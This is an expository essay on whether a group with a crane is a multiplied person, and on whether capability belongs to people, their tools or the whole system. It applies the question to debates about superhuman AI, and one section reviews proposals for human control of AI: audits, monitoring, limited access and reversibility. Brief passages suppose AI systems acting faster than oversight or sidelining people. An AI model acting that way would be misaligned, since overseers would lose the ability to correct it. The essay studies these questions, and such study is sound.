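# People, tools and machines: whether a group with a crane is a multiplied person, and where tool use ends

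## The crane example and the two questions it raises

People in groups can do things that none of them could do alone, and with machines they can do much more. How to describe this is an old puzzle in philosophy, and it has come up again in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). The crane example is a simple illustration. A thousand people want to lift a 300-tonne stone. They cannot do it by hand, because each would have to lift 300 kilograms and they would not all fit around the stone. So they build a crane and work it together to lift the stone.

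People tend to conflate two questions about this lift. The first is whether the group's capability is just one person's capability multiplied by some number. On that view, the thousand people amount to a single enormous person, and the crane makes the number bigger. The second is whether the people or the crane should get credit for lifting the stone.

Answering one question does not settle the other. Someone could agree that a thousand people supply a thousand times one person's effort and still say that the crane did the lifting, because without it that effort would not have moved the stone. Someone else could deny that a group is a multiplied person and still insist that only people lifted the stone.

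### A real case: Rome, 1586

Something close to the example happened in 1586, when Pope Sixtus V had the architect Domenico Fontana move the Vatican obelisk, an Egyptian shaft of red granite, about 270 metres to the front of St Peter's. Tavares, in *The Anatomy of the Architectural Book*, gives its height as 25.3 metres and the workforce as 907. The website History of Information gives its weight as 327 tons. Fontana raised the stone inside a huge timber machine, "part scaffolding and part crane", which he called the castello. Ropes ran from it to forty capstans, upright drums that turn when workers push on bars. According to the Linda Hall Library, a science library in Kansas City, five huge levers helped to lift the shaft off its base, and horses turned the winches along with the men. The visitors' site stpetersbasilica.info gives the number of horses as 75.

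The job required coordination as well as numbers. An uneven pull could have unbalanced the stone, so a trumpet gave the signal to heave and a bell the signal to stop, and everyone else kept silent under threat of severe penalties. The workers also needed a design. The architect Bramante had proposed the same move early in the century, but nothing came of it because, on Tavares's account, the technical skills for such a job had been lost. Rome presumably had enough strong workers in Bramante's day, but it lacked somebody who knew what to do with them. When Sixtus appointed a council to choose a plan, nearly 500 men proposed one, and Fontana won the job by raising and lowering a lead needle in a wooden model.

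Cardinal Silvio Antoniano's inscription on the pedestal credits the Pope, who "transferred" the obelisk "by a laborious task". A line below, in smaller letters, names Fontana as the man who moved and erected it. Neither mentions the 907 workers, the horses or the castello.

### Aristotle's multitude

The idea that a group is a kind of large person goes back at least to Aristotle. In Book III, chapter 11 of the *Politics*, he asks whether the many or the few best citizens should hold power in a city. He suggests that ordinary people may judge better together than a few good men, just as a feast to which many contribute is better than a dinner one person pays for. Each has some share of virtue and prudence, and when they meet they "become in a manner one man, who has many feet, and hands, and senses" (Benjamin Jowett's translation, from the online library IntraText).

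In this remark Aristotle is writing about judgement, and he adds at once that the feet and hands stand for the multitude's mind and disposition. He doesn't claim that every crowd is wise. Hatzistavrou (2021), in *Aristotle on the Authority of the Many*, reads him as claiming that at least some multitude makes better political decisions than the few best citizens.

The feast comparison also fits poorly with simple multiplication, because a thousand guests who all brought the same loaf would make a poor feast. A few lines later, Aristotle gives the example of judging music and poetry, where different people judge different parts and all of them together judge the whole. His "one man" is better than an ordinary man because the contributions differ, which is not the same as multiplying one person's powers by a thousand. The image of the many hands suits both ideas, though, and later writers have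 used it for both.

### What "capability" means

A capability is what a person, group or machine can get done under stated conditions of time, help and equipment. Without those conditions, the word has no definite meaning. The *Mechanical Problems*, a Greek treatise traditionally attributed to Aristotle, opens its discussion of levers with an example. In the text that the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science publishes online, the writer finds it strange that a man with a lever quickly moves the same weight that he cannot move without one. Saying that the man can move the weight doesn't contradict saying that he can't, if the first means with a lever and the second means without one.

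Capability is also distinct from what actually happens. The social psychologist Ivan Steiner wrote in *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity* (1966) that researchers had often failed to separate what groups accomplish from what they are able to accomplish. If half of the thousand oversleep and the stone stays where it is, the group still had the capability but failed to use it.

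For the crane, at least four conditions need fixing.

Time is the most obvious factor. Fontana's teams first raised the obelisk off its supports in one day, 30 April 1586, but the whole task took a year, according to the Linda Hall Library. The number of people and their equipment also matter, and these trade off against each other and against time. With enough gearing and enough time, one person could in principle raise a very heavy stone, moving it a tiny distance with each turn.

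Another question is whether building the tool counts. If the thousand people find a crane already standing in the field, they are operating somebody else's machine, and a count of a thousand leaves out the people who built it. If they must start from nothing, the group needs people who can fell timber, smelt iron and twist rope, and it's no longer obvious where the group ends. The research group AI Impacts, in *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, cites the essay *I, Pencil*, which describes the many processes, each with its own set of skills, that go into a single pencil. Building a crane takes even more processes and skills.

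Everyday comparisons between one person and a group usually change the number of people, the equipment and the time all at once, so they can't show which made the difference. "One person cannot lift the stone" tends to mean one person with bare hands in one afternoon, while "the group can" means a thousand people with a crane and perhaps a year to build it. A fairer test of multiplication would change only the number of people. It would compare a thousand people with one person, and either both would have a crane or neither would.

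### Kinds of task, and process loss

Whether more people help depends on the task. In a 1972 book that psychologists still use, Steiner classified group tasks by whether members can divide the work, whether the aim is quantity or quality, and how individual efforts combine into a group result. *Group Performance and Leadership* (Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck, 2012) explains his scheme clearly. The last criterion is the one that bears on the crane.

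In an additive task, such as digging a long ditch, the group's output is the sum of its members' outputs, so twice as many diggers should dig twice the length. It is fair to describe such a group as a multiplied person, at least in terms of what it could do at its best.

In an any-member task, which Steiner called disjunctive, the group succeeds if one member finds the answer and the others accept it. A hard mathematical problem is the usual example. Each extra person helps less than the one before. If each member works independently and has a chance *p* of solving the problem, the chance that at least one of *N* members solves it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With *p* at one half, two people have a 75% chance and three have 87.5%, while the twenty-first person adds less than one in a million to that chance. A larger group is more likely to have a good member, but it is still only as good as its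 best member, and nobody in it has become a better mathematician.

Steiner also described conjunctive and discretionary tasks. In a conjunctive task every member must succeed, so adding people tends to worsen the group's performance. A roped party of climbers, for example, moves at the pace of its slowest member. In a discretionary task the group decides how to combine its members' contributions.

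The crane example needs one more kind of task, which is not among Steiner's. A threshold task, such as lifting one heavy stone, yields nothing until some level of strength or skill is reached. Aristotle argued in *Physics* that if a certain force moves a load a certain distance, half the force will not necessarily move it half as far, and may not move it at all; otherwise one man might move a ship. Threshold tasks complicate the idea that a group is a multiplied person. If we count the stones that one person can lift alone, the result is zero, and multiplying it by a thousand still gives zero. But if we measure the force of each person's pull, the forces add up until they are enough to lift the stone. The same lift is additive by one measure and all-or-nothing by the other, so anyone who asks whether the group is "a thousand times stronger" has to say which measure they mean.

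Real jobs mix these types of task. Hauling on the capstans in Rome was an additive task, and getting the obelisk off its base was a threshold task. The search for a design looked more like an any-member task, since one workable plan among hundreds was enough if the council could recognise it. Fontana's model with the lead needle helped the council do that.

A group's best possible result, given the task and what its members bring to it, is its potential. Most groups fall short of it, and the shortfall is process loss. Rope-pulling is the standard illustration. Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974), in *The Ringelmann effect*, had people pull alone and in groups of up to six, and found that the average pull per person dropped as the group grew to two and then three, with little further drop after that. (Later researchers added process gains to the account, for groups that beat their potential.)

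Process losses also occur when groups think together, because a group can fail to use an answer that one of its members already has. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe a 1954 study in which three-man American aircrews worked on a problem. Crews failed to adopt the right answer about one time in ten when the pilot had it before the discussion, but over a third of the time when the gunner, the lowest in rank, had it.

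Teams of AI systems can show a similar gap. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested thirteen small language models in teams of up to thirty copies of the same model, and told the copies to answer before giving any reasons. On school mathematics problems, the chance that at least one copy was right rose from 34.3% with one copy to 54.4% with thirty. But having the copies vote achieved almost none of that gain, because the most popular answer was often wrong.

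Fontana's trumpet, bell and enforced silence look like precautions against process loss. The castello is harder to classify. Steiner counted tools, along with knowledge and skills, among the resources that members bring to a task, which makes the crane one of the group's resources by definition. That convention is sensible for predicting how much a group will get done, but it gives someone who thinks the crane did the lifting no reason to change their mind.

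### Why the unit of comparison matters

The meaning of "stronger than a human" and "smarter than a human" depends on what counts as the human. A small motor hoist is stronger than one person with bare hands, but much weaker than Fontana's 907 workers with their horses and castello. AI Impacts points out that groups and institutions also routinely outperform individuals at thinking; a hospital, for instance, can treat more kinds of illness than any one person who works there. Compared with a lone person, superhuman performance is already common. People disagree about whether that makes any organisation a superintelligence, a system that greatly outperforms people at nearly all thinking tasks. One reader replied on the same page that corporations are not superintelligences, since outsiders can often see how a company could better achieve its own goals. What counts as the machine can vary too.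 Cosmos Institute, in *Faster Horses*, argues that it is a mistake to picture advanced AI as a solitary worker, because the capability may come from many systems and people working together. A claim that AI is "superhuman" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how many people, with what tools and how much time, are being compared with how many machines, with how much human help.

There are three main answers to the question of who or what lifted the stone. The first is that the people did, because they wanted it lifted, built the crane and worked it, and the crane was their equipment, as a lever would have been. The second is that the crane did, because it bore a load that no person, and no crowd of people with bare hands, could have borne. The third is that only the organised whole of the people, the crane and the arrangement that makes them work together can lift such a stone, and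 that the capability belongs to no part separately.

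## The view that what people do with tools is human ability

Someone who drives a nail with a hammer says "I drove the nail in", and other people credit the person rather than the hammer, because the person wanted the nail in the wall, chose the hammer, aimed it and stopped when the job was done. People who credit Fontana's workers rather than the castello can reason in the same way, since the castello was also a tool that people built and worked, though it was much bigger than a hammer.

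On this view, it doesn't matter that no unaided person could have raised the stone. We credit a carpenter with driving a nail, though nobody can do that with bare hands. So anyone who credits the crane with the lift, rather than the people using it, needs a reason beyond the load being too heavy for human strength.

### Power rather than intelligence

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under their control, and that treating it like a separate species is a mistake. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

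Their argument begins with a popular diagram that ranks animals, people and future AI along a single line of intelligence, with AI far ahead. They object that intelligence has no clear definition across species, let alone a single scale. They also think it is the wrong thing to measure, because AI's effects on the world depend on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment.

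Modern people differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet they can change the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this power to knowledge, tools and technology, including AI. They write that modern people are in a sense already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can use tools and "subsume other intelligences" into their own, so a person with an AI system can draw on whatever it does well. They therefore see no useful sense in which AI is "more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI". If this is right, they argue, keeping control of AI is much easier than the usual picture of a giant mind in a box suggests.

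The comparison with our ancestors is a fairly good test, because brains stayed roughly the same while knowledge, tools and the number of people changed. It strongly suggests that those changes account for most of the difference in power between a forager and a modern engineer. But because brains hardly varied, it can't show how much a better brain would add. The tools in that history also did very little without somebody using them, which may not be true of AI.

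An earlier journal article, *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018), draws a similar distinction in different terms. It uses "intelligence" to mean an individual's cognitive capacity and "techne" to mean a more general ability to solve problems, including with technology. By these definitions, building a crane increases people's techne but not their intelligence.

### The chess exception and the two predictions

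Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the argument has exceptions. In chess, human slowness matters so much that machines far outperform people, and a person who teams up with a chess program can hardly do better than play whatever move it recommends. Narayanan and Kapoor expect few real-world tasks to be like chess. In the few that need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can build narrow automated tools for the fast parts while people control the system as a whole.

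Narayanan and Kapoor think that in many other areas people already perform about as well as anything could, because the outcome is partly random. An unforeseeable scandal can decide an election after the forecasts are published, so even an ideal forecaster would sometimes be wrong. They call such unavoidable mistakes "irreducible error".

They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

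The condition about self-interest excludes much existing evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor point to one set of experiments in which some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others had to give a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity anyway, so we can't tell from these results whether a machine could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor say it isn't clear how much allowance the two predictions should make for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience or poor calibration (giving probabilities that don't match how often things happen). A generous allowance would make the predictions hard to refute. Even so, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply that overlaps with one by the writer Scott Alexander, says they have already been falsified or soon will be.

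### What separates people from chimpanzees

People who expect AI to far surpass humanity often say that it will be to us as we are to chimpanzees. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that this comparison misunderstands how humans and chimpanzees differ. He accepts that individual humans are better at learning language, learning from others and cooperating. But he thinks today's enormous gap comes from the later development of symbolic language that can express science, and of technology that each generation improves on.

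Vinding calls these zero-to-one differences. A species can go from having no physics to having some physics only once, and after that it can only improve it. He also points out that most of the gap opened up between early and modern humans, through thousands of years of culture. Early humans presumably had much the same potential to learn mathematics, but nobody to teach them.

Vinding takes the idea further in his book *Reflections on Intelligence*. According to Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive AI scenarios*, Vinding defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and thinks this ability consists of having tools. These tools include physical devices, vocal cords, the brain's specialised processes for jobs such as recognising faces, the ideas we get from people around us, and the economy that lets us buy a laptop none of us could make.

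This is a problem for anyone who uses the argument to give people the credit. If a person's brain is one more tool, it is hard to say who is using all the tools. Vinding's list supports the claim that the capability belongs to a large system at least as well as the claim that it belongs to people.

He also imagines a tribe of thirty humans beside a tribe of thirty chimpanzees, and remarks that the two tribes "rule the Earth about equally little". He says humans are set apart by a modest ability to accumulate information, which becomes powerful when millions of people use it together. The example is useful because it holds numbers constant. But thirty actual foragers would bring language and know-how with them, and a tribe without these would be unlike any group that has existed. Given enough time, only the human tribe would be likely to build libraries. As Vinding accepts, the ability to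 accumulate information depends on the human brain, so the example shows that a brain isn't enough by itself, but not that better brains would make little difference.

Vinding uses chess ratings to argue that people are nearer the upper limit than we might think. He puts an early beginner at about 300 points, the highest rating any human has reached at 2882, and the best possible machine at around 3600. The gap between beginner and champion is therefore much larger than the one between champion and the best possible machine. By his own figures, though, a player 700 points behind would win only about 1.5% of the time, so being fairly close to the limit may be little help in a contest against an opponent who is closer.

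Sotala finds another part of Vinding's case weaker. Vinding argued that any AI system would have to work with human society for a long time, because economies depend on so much unwritten know-how, such as which knobs to turn on an oil rig. Sotala replies that such knowledge is mostly pattern recognition, which machines were getting good at. He mentions a DeepMind AI system that improved power efficiency at Google's data centres by 15%, although engineers had already optimised them heavily. Businesses also have a reason to rebuild their work around AI so that they no longer need the old know-how. Sotala notes that software in Amazon's warehouses arranges the goods in an order that makes little sense to people and tells the workers where to go.

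In that warehouse the workers do the carrying and the software does much of the directing, which is nearly the reverse of a carpenter using a hammer. Sotala thinks the reversal could go further. AI systems might trade with people at first and later deal mainly with each other, because people would be too slow. For a mind a thousand times faster than ours, waiting for an hour of human work would feel like waiting about a month and a half. Power would still come from a large society with many tools, as Vinding says, but people might not be the ones using that power.

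### Intelligence held outside the brain

François Chollet, who created the deep learning software Keras, made a related argument in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He disputed the idea that an AI system slightly smarter than people could design a better one, which would design a better one still, until AI far surpassed human intelligence. Chollet argued that most human intelligence is outside our brains, in books, computers, mathematics, science and the internet. "We are our tools", he wrote. He thought a clever person raised in the jungle would be only "a hairless ape", and a superhuman brain in a human body would probably achieve no more today than a clever person does. He expected civilisation as a whole, rather than any individual, to create superhuman AI.

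If Chollet is right about where intelligence is, a new AI system adds to human intelligence, much as a new library would. He also concluded that better brains would not speed up progress much, since our problem-solving already improves through our collective tools.

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the essay almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. He agrees that minds depend on their surroundings but asks why that should limit them. Chimpanzees depend on their surroundings too, and this didn't stop humans from becoming much smarter than chimpanzees.

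Chollet cited children who grow up outside human society and never develop normal human intelligence. Yudkowsky compares this with eyesight. The brain's visual system doesn't develop properly without light, but nobody concludes that the light contains the ability to see. Children had both light and company as humans evolved, so natural selection didn't favor brains that could develop without them.

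He also gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. No human could reinvent centuries of Go strategy alone and then beat the masters, but AlphaGo Zero did this in three days without studying any human games. This disproves the claim that a mind must start from what a civilisation has learned in order to get past it. It's less clear how far the lesson extends beyond Go, which has fixed rules and where mistakes in practice games do almost no harm. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took over two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous.

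Chollet's claim that brains were never much of a bottleneck in designing AI looks doubtful too. Yudkowsky asks us to imagine AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster, with the same access to computers but no new physical experiments. He guesses that progress might be 50 times faster rather than 1,000. Even if that number is wrong, it would be very surprising if progress didn't speed up at all.

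His best point for the crane dispute is that an AI system could have tools too. If books, computers and laboratories make people powerful, they should also make a machine that can use them powerful. Chollet and Vinding give good reasons to think that equipment matters a great deal to whoever has it, but much weaker reasons to think that the user will always be a person.

### The same lifting with more power

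Some people would replace the word "superintelligent" with "super-equipped". They say that the advantages researchers expect advanced AI to have are more speed, more memory, many copies and instant sharing of knowledge, and that none of these is a new kind of thinking. Likewise, a crane does the same lifting as a person, with more power. They add that if a machine's answer could never be explained to people, even with unlimited time and teaching, there would be no reason to call it intelligent.

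Whether a crane and a pair of arms do "the same" lifting depends on how we describe it. Both raise weights, but by different mechanisms. The amount of power can also matter more than the phrase suggests, especially when a task requires some minimum amount. For practical purposes, a person can't do a calculation that would take them ten thousand years.

The argument also doesn't show that people deserve the credit. If a crane does the same thing as a person, only more powerfully, that seems like a reason to say the crane lifted the stone. The argument may be more useful as one about danger. On this account, we should worry about ordinary faults at great speed and scale. For example, a system with badly chosen goals could be running a power grid and do damage before anyone notices. That worry depends on how much control people have over the system.

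### Whether people stay in charge

A carpenter's control over a hammer needs no argument, because the hammer stops when the carpenter puts it down, but Narayanan and Kapoor have to argue that people control AI. They describe their thesis as partly a prediction and partly a recommendation, and they spend a good deal of the essay on how control could work.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer a range of controls that don't require a person to approve every decision. Companies can audit a system before and during use, monitor it and call in a person when something looks wrong, limit what it can access, and make its actions reversible. Requiring approval for every decision would lose most of the benefit of automation, and they expect that either the person would end up approving everything without looking or a less careful competitor would win. As machines take over more tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor expect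 a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it, much as people in factories now monitor assembly lines instead of doing everything by hand. They think market forces will encourage this, because poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be profitable.

*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on a discussion forum, questions the comparison with earlier machines. When machines replaced muscle power, people moved on to work that used their brains, and it isn't obvious what they would move on to if machines replaced brain power as well. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is supervision, but that is also brain work. They admit that there will be an "ever-present temptation" to let AI do larger jobs from start to finish. They expect the risks to discourage this, but if competition can lead people to stop approving every decision,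 it might lead them to give up lighter kinds of checking too.

Using the comparison with AI-assisted people to show that control is manageable is also somewhat circular. An AI system helps people only if it does roughly what they want, so the comparison assumes that the system will cooperate. The methods of control have to provide the evidence for that assumption.

Narayanan was still defending the thesis in 2026. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, he told Mounk that many bottlenecks lie between better AI and its effects on the world, so those effects will take decades, and that people have "a lot of collective agency" over them. Ezra Klein (2026), in the October podcast episode *Intelligence Isn't Power*, presents the case in similar terms, as the view that AI is close enough to past revolutionary technologies that we have a road map for dealing with it. In *A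 guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) announced that they were turning their framework into a book, to be published in 2027.

### Whether the view is true by definition

Suppose a machine working alone achieves a result of *A* on some task. Now give it a human partner who is free to accept its answers and has time to do so. The best result the pair can achieve, *B*, must be at least as good, because the person can simply agree with the machine every time. So *B* ≥ *A*. (The pair may do worse in practice if the person overrules good answers, which is a process loss.)

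It follows that no machine can outperform the best possible team of a person and that machine. This is true of every machine, even one whose user has no idea what the machine is doing. If Narayanan and Kapoor meant only this, their claim would be correct, but we would learn nothing about AI from it.

Hackett, in *The biggest mistake in AI research*, comes closer to making the view true by definition. He writes that "a computer is a human playing chess", though at a distance in time and space, because a human had to program it. On this view a program can never beat a grandmaster, because the programmers always win. By the same reasoning, a chess teacher could claim to have won all her pupils' games. But the programmers would lose if they played the grandmaster themselves, and we need some way to say so.

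Narayanan and Kapoor have a good reply to the charge that their view is empty. They say that machines dramatically outperform people at chess, which they couldn't say if any success counted as human once a person was involved. Their predictions also compare AI with trained people using simple tools, rather than with people who have the same AI. If teams of forecasters with spreadsheets lost to an AI system clearly and often, the forecasting prediction would be wrong.

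They could add that their question was always about power. A person who copies a program's chess moves has still decided to play and can stop at any time, while the program has no purpose of its own in winning. This seems right, and it explains why the inscription in Rome could credit a Pope who never touched a rope. But a person can choose the goal and call a halt without being able to find the moves, just as the Pope could have the obelisk raised without knowing how to raise it.

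## The view that the machine, not the person, has the ability

Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company Google DeepMind, said in the company's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025) that people can't outrun a dragster over 100 metres and "can't lift more than a crane". He expects machines to surpass people at thinking too, and sees no more reason to treat human intelligence as an upper limit than human strength or speed.

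Legg assumes that the crane does the lifting, and there is a simple case for this. A woman who climbs into the cab of a crane is no stronger than she was on the ground. If the cable snaps, she lifts nothing, though she is as skilled and as keen as before. With a crane twice as powerful, she can lift twice as much without extra effort. How much she can lift depends on the crane, so the ability seems to belong to the crane.

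The broken crane doesn't settle whether the machine has the ability, because a working crane with no driver lifts nothing either. Replacing either the driver or the crane is a better test. Another competent driver can lift the same load with the same crane, but the original driver can't lift it with a much smaller one. With very heavy stones, nearly all the difference comes from the equipment, whereas in a race between identical cars it comes from the drivers. The test shows which part accounts for a difference in results, and the answer depends on what we compare.

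Legg also says that people can't see further than the Hubble telescope, which fits his argument less well. A crane raises a stone whether or not anyone is watching, but we naturally say that astronomers see further with a telescope, not that the telescope sees. Legg adds that nobody knows more than Google. A large library also stores more facts than anyone can remember, and we don't usually say that it knows things. Winning at chess is more like lifting, since a program's moves win the game even if nobody understands them.

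### Seven proofs that machines cannot be large

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), released on 1 April, parodies familiar objections to superhuman AI by applying them to size instead of intelligence. It gives seven arguments that no machine could ever be bigger than a person. Some are only silly, such as the one that combines quantum mechanics with Gödel's incompleteness theorem and leaves out the details as too technical, but three bear on the crane.

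One argument is that "human-level largeness" has no clear meaning, because it could refer to height, weight, volume or "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height". Any machine will be larger than people by some measures and smaller by others, so predictions of machines larger than people are supposedly meaningless.

Another argument is that people already have "universal largeness". A person can get taller by standing on a chair or wider by putting on a thick sweater, and people have joined their bodies together to reach heights of up to 12 metres. No law of physics limits this, so people can be any size, and no machine could really be larger than a person.

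The last step is mistaken. Even if, for every machine, some possible arrangement of people and props would be larger, it doesn't follow that any actual person is larger than a cargo ship. To match the ship's size, people would need time, materials and many other people. The same objection applies to the claim that people can always extend their abilities with tools.

The chair raises a different problem. A doctor measuring a child's height would ask the child to get down from it, much as someone who credits the crane wants to measure the driver's strength outside the cab. The doctor is right to do this because she wants to know about the child's body, but a parent who wants to know whether the child can reach the biscuits should include the chair.

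The argument closest to Narayanan and Kapoor's is that no machine could ever be larger than "that same machine and a human together". This is true, but a 70-kilogram person who boards a 400-tonne aircraft adds less than 0.02% to the total weight.

In their satire, Garfinkel and colleagues show that these objections aren't enough on their own, since they would also rule out large lorries. They don't show that machines will outdo people at thinking. We have good ways to measure size and plenty of large machines to look at, and a critic could reply that we have neither for intelligence. Size also has nothing to do with who is in charge. Together, a train and a person standing on its roof are larger than the train alone, but the person has no say in where it goes. Eight years later, Narayanan and Kapoor were mainly concerned with whether people could direct AI, which the satire doesn't address.

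### Clear differences and rising records

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 forecast scenario, uses the satire as its favourite reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about ranking intelligence. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* accepts that some comparisons have no clear answer, such as whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person. But a jumbo jet is plainly larger than a person, and the awkward cases give us no reason to doubt it. Likewise, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but he was certainly smarter than a tree shrew. The group thinks that if AI systems come to differ from us that much, arguing about the exact meaning of "smarter" will be just as pointless.

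This is a good answer to anyone who thinks such comparisons are always meaningless, but it doesn't show whether AI will get that far ahead. For that, the group relies on its forecast that AI will begin to improve itself rapidly within two to ten years. Someone can doubt that forecast and still agree with everything the group says about shrews.

A shrew with a piano and a music teacher would be no closer to playing like Mozart, but a person can lift what a crane lifts by operating one. A big difference in ability therefore matters less if the weaker side can use the stronger. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to be able to use AI this way. The AI Futures Project thinks that methods of control might work while AI is close to human level, but doubts that AI will stay at that level.

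The group also disputes the idea that human performance is close to the limit in forecasting and persuasion. It agrees that some errors are unavoidable, but sees no reason why the best people can do should be the best possible. Humans evolved on the African savannah, where there was no selection for forecasting elections as accurately as possible. The group also doubts that there is a single human level. The most skilled person in a village of 100 will usually lose to the most skilled person in a city of a million, and people keep breaking records as methods improve.

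AI Futures Project uses the recent history of forecasting to show how the supposed limit has moved. In 1980 a cautious observer would probably have chosen professional pundits as the best forecasters there could be. From about 1985 the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied forecasting with formal statistics and found a small number of "superforecasters" who did better. Around 2015 the forecasting site Metaculus developed ways to weight many people's predictions so that the crowd could beat individuals. AI Futures Project also asks whether someone in 500,000 BC would have put the limit at the skill of the average *Homo erectus*.

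This history is a strong reason to distrust anyone who says today's best performers can't be beaten. But it doesn't show how much room for improvement is left, and the group says there may not be much in forecasting.

Much of the progress also came from teams, formulas and software, which is awkward for the view that the machine has the ability. Narayanan and Kapoor count all of these on the human side, and their prediction is about trained people who have them. In this history, people with better tools overtook people with worse ones, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

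### Companies and the efficiency test

Yudkowsky denies that companies are superintelligences. If a large group could already be one, AI that outperforms individuals would be nothing new. His test is whether companies are efficient. An agent is efficient, relative to you, if you can't find a better way to achieve its goals than the one it chooses. According to *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site to which he contributed, companies are not efficient in this sense.

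Suppose you claim that a plan would achieve an expected value of *M*, judged by the agent's own goals, but the agent does something else. If the agent is efficient relative to you, either its choice will achieve at least *M* or you were wrong about your plan. A grandmaster playing without a computer should treat a modern chess program this way and conclude that a strange move is better than it looks.

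The same idea applies to beliefs. We would dismiss someone who claimed a secret way to predict 10% changes in the share prices of big American companies from public information, because traders would already have used it if it worked.

Companies fail this test, because a company could quite believably do 10% better by its own standards if it changed something, and outsiders can sometimes see what. In a comment on the AI Impacts page that uses much of the same wording as Arbital, a reader notes that share prices often jump when a company fires its chief executive. Investors may have known about a mistake for years, but they couldn't make money by correcting it, so it continued. The reader adds that if companies were efficient, we could get the best nuclear plant design anyone could imagine just by paying a company under a sufficiently well-written contract.

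The test is very strict. The same commenter accepts that even chess programs far better than any human sometimes make real mistakes that humans can recognize. A system could likewise greatly outperform people at nearly all thinking tasks and still occasionally make a blunder that somebody notices. Companies' visible mistakes therefore don't prove that they aren't superintelligences.

A reply on the AI Impacts page says that a company may be inefficient compared with a market, which combines the thinking of many more people, but that institutions can still become efficient relative to the people who set them up. The writer hopes to learn from cases where people tried to constrain such an institution in advance.

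Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* notes that we can't catch a 2015 chess engine systematically choosing moves for any reason except to win, at least "personally and without machine assistance". Someone with a better engine might well catch it. This supports the point that the comparison matters, since the 2015 engine is efficient relative to a lone person but perhaps not to a person with a machine.

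This doesn't make companies superintelligent, because individuals can still do better than them at some things. A passer-by can't improve the way a chip manufacturer etches silicon, but may notice that its website is broken. Most companies are similarly easy to improve on outside the areas they specialise in.

Another of these tests may be too easy to pass. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes an AI system whose solutions people might not recognise even if they heard about them in advance, just as someone in the 11th century might not recognise the blueprint for a modern air conditioner. But the people who designed the air conditioner had brains much like those of people in the 11th century, and about a thousand more years of accumulated knowledge. An ordinary engineering firm therefore already has this property compared with medieval people.

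### Broader and higher ability

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, agrees that SpaceX can design a better rocket than any single engineer could. It employs one person who is excellent at engines, another who is excellent at aerodynamics, and so on. This gives the company a broader range of abilities than any person could have, but on each part of the job it is about as good as its specialists. Miles expects that advanced AI could have a broader range of abilities than a person and also be much better at each task.

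A group can do somewhat better than one person by asking everyone for an idea and choosing the best. Miles models this by assuming that the quality of ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. If the ideas are independent, the best of two will average about 111, the best of a hundred about 150, and the best of a thousand about 165. The first 99 extra people therefore add about 50 points, and the next 900 add only 15. Miles quotes lower figures for the larger teams, but his gains shrink in the same way. Real groups would do worse, because people who work together tend to have similar ideas.

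They also have to recognise the best idea when they hear it. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that commentators at first thought was a mistake, but it turned out to be very important. Miles thinks that a company playing Go would never have chosen that move, even if an employee had suggested it. He seems right about that case, but his point doesn't apply to every kind of problem. Researchers can see in a trial that patients recover on a new drug without understanding why it works, although this can take years.

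Miles's example of a group failing to gain height is a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov, then world champion, and a team of internet users who voted on their moves. Microsoft (1999), which ran the event, reported that the team resigned at move 62, after four months, with 51% voting to give up.

The game may not have been a good test of a crowd. In *kasparov versus the world*, Nielsen describes how Irina Krush, one of the team's four official advisers, came to coordinate its play. Between moves 10 and 50 the team always played the move she recommended, even when the other advisers disagreed. Kasparov later claimed he had really been playing against her management team, though Krush rejected this. If he was even partly right, we can learn little from the game about what thousands of people can do by combining their ideas. Beating the world champion is also a high bar, and the team may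 have played far better than most of its members could have alone.

Speed is a clearer limit. A company can do a great deal of work in a month by dividing it up, but it can't react to a single event faster than the people who have to deal with it. This matters because a data centre can work much faster than a brain. Legg told Google DeepMind that signals travel at about 30 metres per second in the brain and at up to the speed of light in a data centre. He put the signalling frequency at 100 or 200 cycles per second in the brain and 10 billion in a data centre. He also said that a brain runs on about 20 watts, while a data centre could use 200 megawatts.

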